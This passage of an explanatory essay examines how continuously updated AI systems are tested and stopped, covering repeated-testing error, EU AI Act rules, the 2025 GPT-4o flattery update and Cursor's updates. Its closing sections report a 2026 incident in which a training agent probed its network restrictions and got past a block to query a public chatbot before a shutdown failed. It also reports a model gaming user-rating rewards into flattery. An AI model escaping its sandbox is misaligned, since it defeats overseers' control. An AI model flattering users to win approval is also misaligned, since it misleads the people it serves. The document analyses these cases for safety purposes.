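Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If a test wrongly passes an unacceptable version 5% of the time, and a company submits 24 such versions over two years, the chance that at least one passes is 71%. The company could divide the 5% among the 24 tests. With 1,000 test patients and a success rate of 0.80, that would widen the margin from about 2.1 to 3.6 percentage points, which seems a modest loss of precision.

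A program that detects tumours in scans can be tested on old scans with known diagnoses, because its answer doesn't change what was in the scan. A program that chooses insulin doses is harder to test, because old records can't directly show what would have happened if a patient had received a different dose. The company would need new patients, a reliable simulation or records in which doses varied at random, and it may not have time to get them if it updates the program every month.

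### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats changes planned in advance similarly. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined and documented it at the first assessment. The provider therefore has to describe, before the system has learned anything from real use, how far the system and its performance may change.

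Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The messaging clinic would have this problem if its system stopped sending a good wording to older patients after a few early failures and so never corrected its mistake. Continued exploration is one remedy, but the article leaves the choice to the provider. The article also mentions backup plans as a possible way to make systems more robust, but it doesn't require a baseline whose value is known.

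Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. It doesn't set a minimum level of performance, a limit on false alarms or a maximum detection delay. A provider could collect every outcome and still look mainly at the average since launch, which is slow to show a recent drop. A recent average or a test that restarts regularly would serve the article's purpose much better.

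Under the Act, several parties can stop a system without waiting for a confidence interval to fall below a threshold. The system's design must allow a human overseer to interrupt it. A hospital that has reason to think the system presents a serious risk must suspend its use and inform the provider, and national authorities can order the provider to withdraw it.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date of these rules for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A hospital planning a deployment should check which date currently applies to its type of system.

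### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published explanations on 29 April and 2 May. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' past ratings and then released it as a fixed version, so it wasn't learning continuously.

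According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w overall and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The two scores are equal at w = 1/3, where the main signal still has twice the weight of user approval. Above that, training favours the flattering reply.

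Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

A bound on the current value of user approval would have made the mistake more likely. Including more users in the comparison would have narrowed the interval and made OpenAI more confident that people liked the new version. The testers' objection was vague and came from far fewer people, but it concerned something the ratings didn't measure.

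OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery and then restored an earlier version, which took about a day. It also said that it would block future releases for such behaviour, even if the only evidence was qualitative, such as testers' concerns, and the user comparisons looked good on average.

### Cursor's frequent updates

Cursor updates its models much more often, about every two hours for Tab, and uses programmers' responses as the reward. If a new version of its coding agent, Composer, fails the tests before release, Cursor can hold it back and keep using the old one.

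Cursor's accounts of Tab and Composer give no bound on the current value, although the company has more than enough data for one. Tab handles about 280,000 requests a minute. If Cursor sent 1% of them to a new version, it would have 280,000 results after 100 minutes. Jain's simplified reward lies between −0.25 and 0.75, so Hoeffding's inequality would give the new version's average reward to within about 0.003 with 95% confidence. The real margin would be wider because many requests come from the same programmers, so their results aren't independent.

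Such a test would roughly double the time between collecting data and releasing a version to everyone. Without it, Cursor gets an interval for the latest version just as it is about to replace that version. Testing on 1% of requests is a form of tracking, and it would be a small burden for a service of this size.

The larger weakness is again the reward, as Composer's invalid commands and evasive questions showed. An accepted suggestion can also contain an error that nobody notices for weeks, and by then Cursor may have replaced the model dozens of times. Returning to an earlier version would stop new errors of that kind, but it wouldn't remove those already in customers' code.

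### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents and were unrelated to any bound on average performance. They affected models in training, not systems learning from customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests.

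A second pause followed an incident on 20 September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* describes an exercise in which an agent had to find obscure information without internet access. When its searches failed, it started probing the restrictions. They blocked a direct attempt to reach a public chatbot, but the agent later got through. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France and then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. An automatic shutdown failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after an alert.

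OpenAI said its safety case, the structured argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions. The company stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools.

One incident was enough because it contradicted an assumption. Monitoring average performance would have been the wrong way to detect the problem, since the agent's success rate might even have risen after it got outside help. Statistical evidence about such rare events also accumulates slowly. If a company observes no escapes in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an escape per run is about 3/n. The company would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to bring that limit down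 to 1 in 1,000, and the result would apply only if later models behaved like the earlier ones.

Before restarting the affected training, OpenAI wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to have the system deliberately attacked to look for others. This condition also differed from a performance threshold. OpenAI could do both during the pause, so pausing didn't cut off the evidence needed to restart. In the messaging clinic, returning to the old reminder can cut off the evidence needed to resume.

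According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, some services had kept connections to the training environment for purposes such as logging. OpenAI's testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of them that gave limited access to the internet. The company fixed the weaknesses and resumed training, but with no internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. In terms of the three-way rule, OpenAI moved from pausing to something like tracking, though it limited the model's exposure by restricting network access instead of the number of patients.

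During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. A safety case can include a performance bound, but it also has to state what would make the bound irrelevant, such as a way for the system to escape the test environment.

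OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the September pause lasted 11 days. It also describes a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is much faster than the two and a half hours it took in September, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order.
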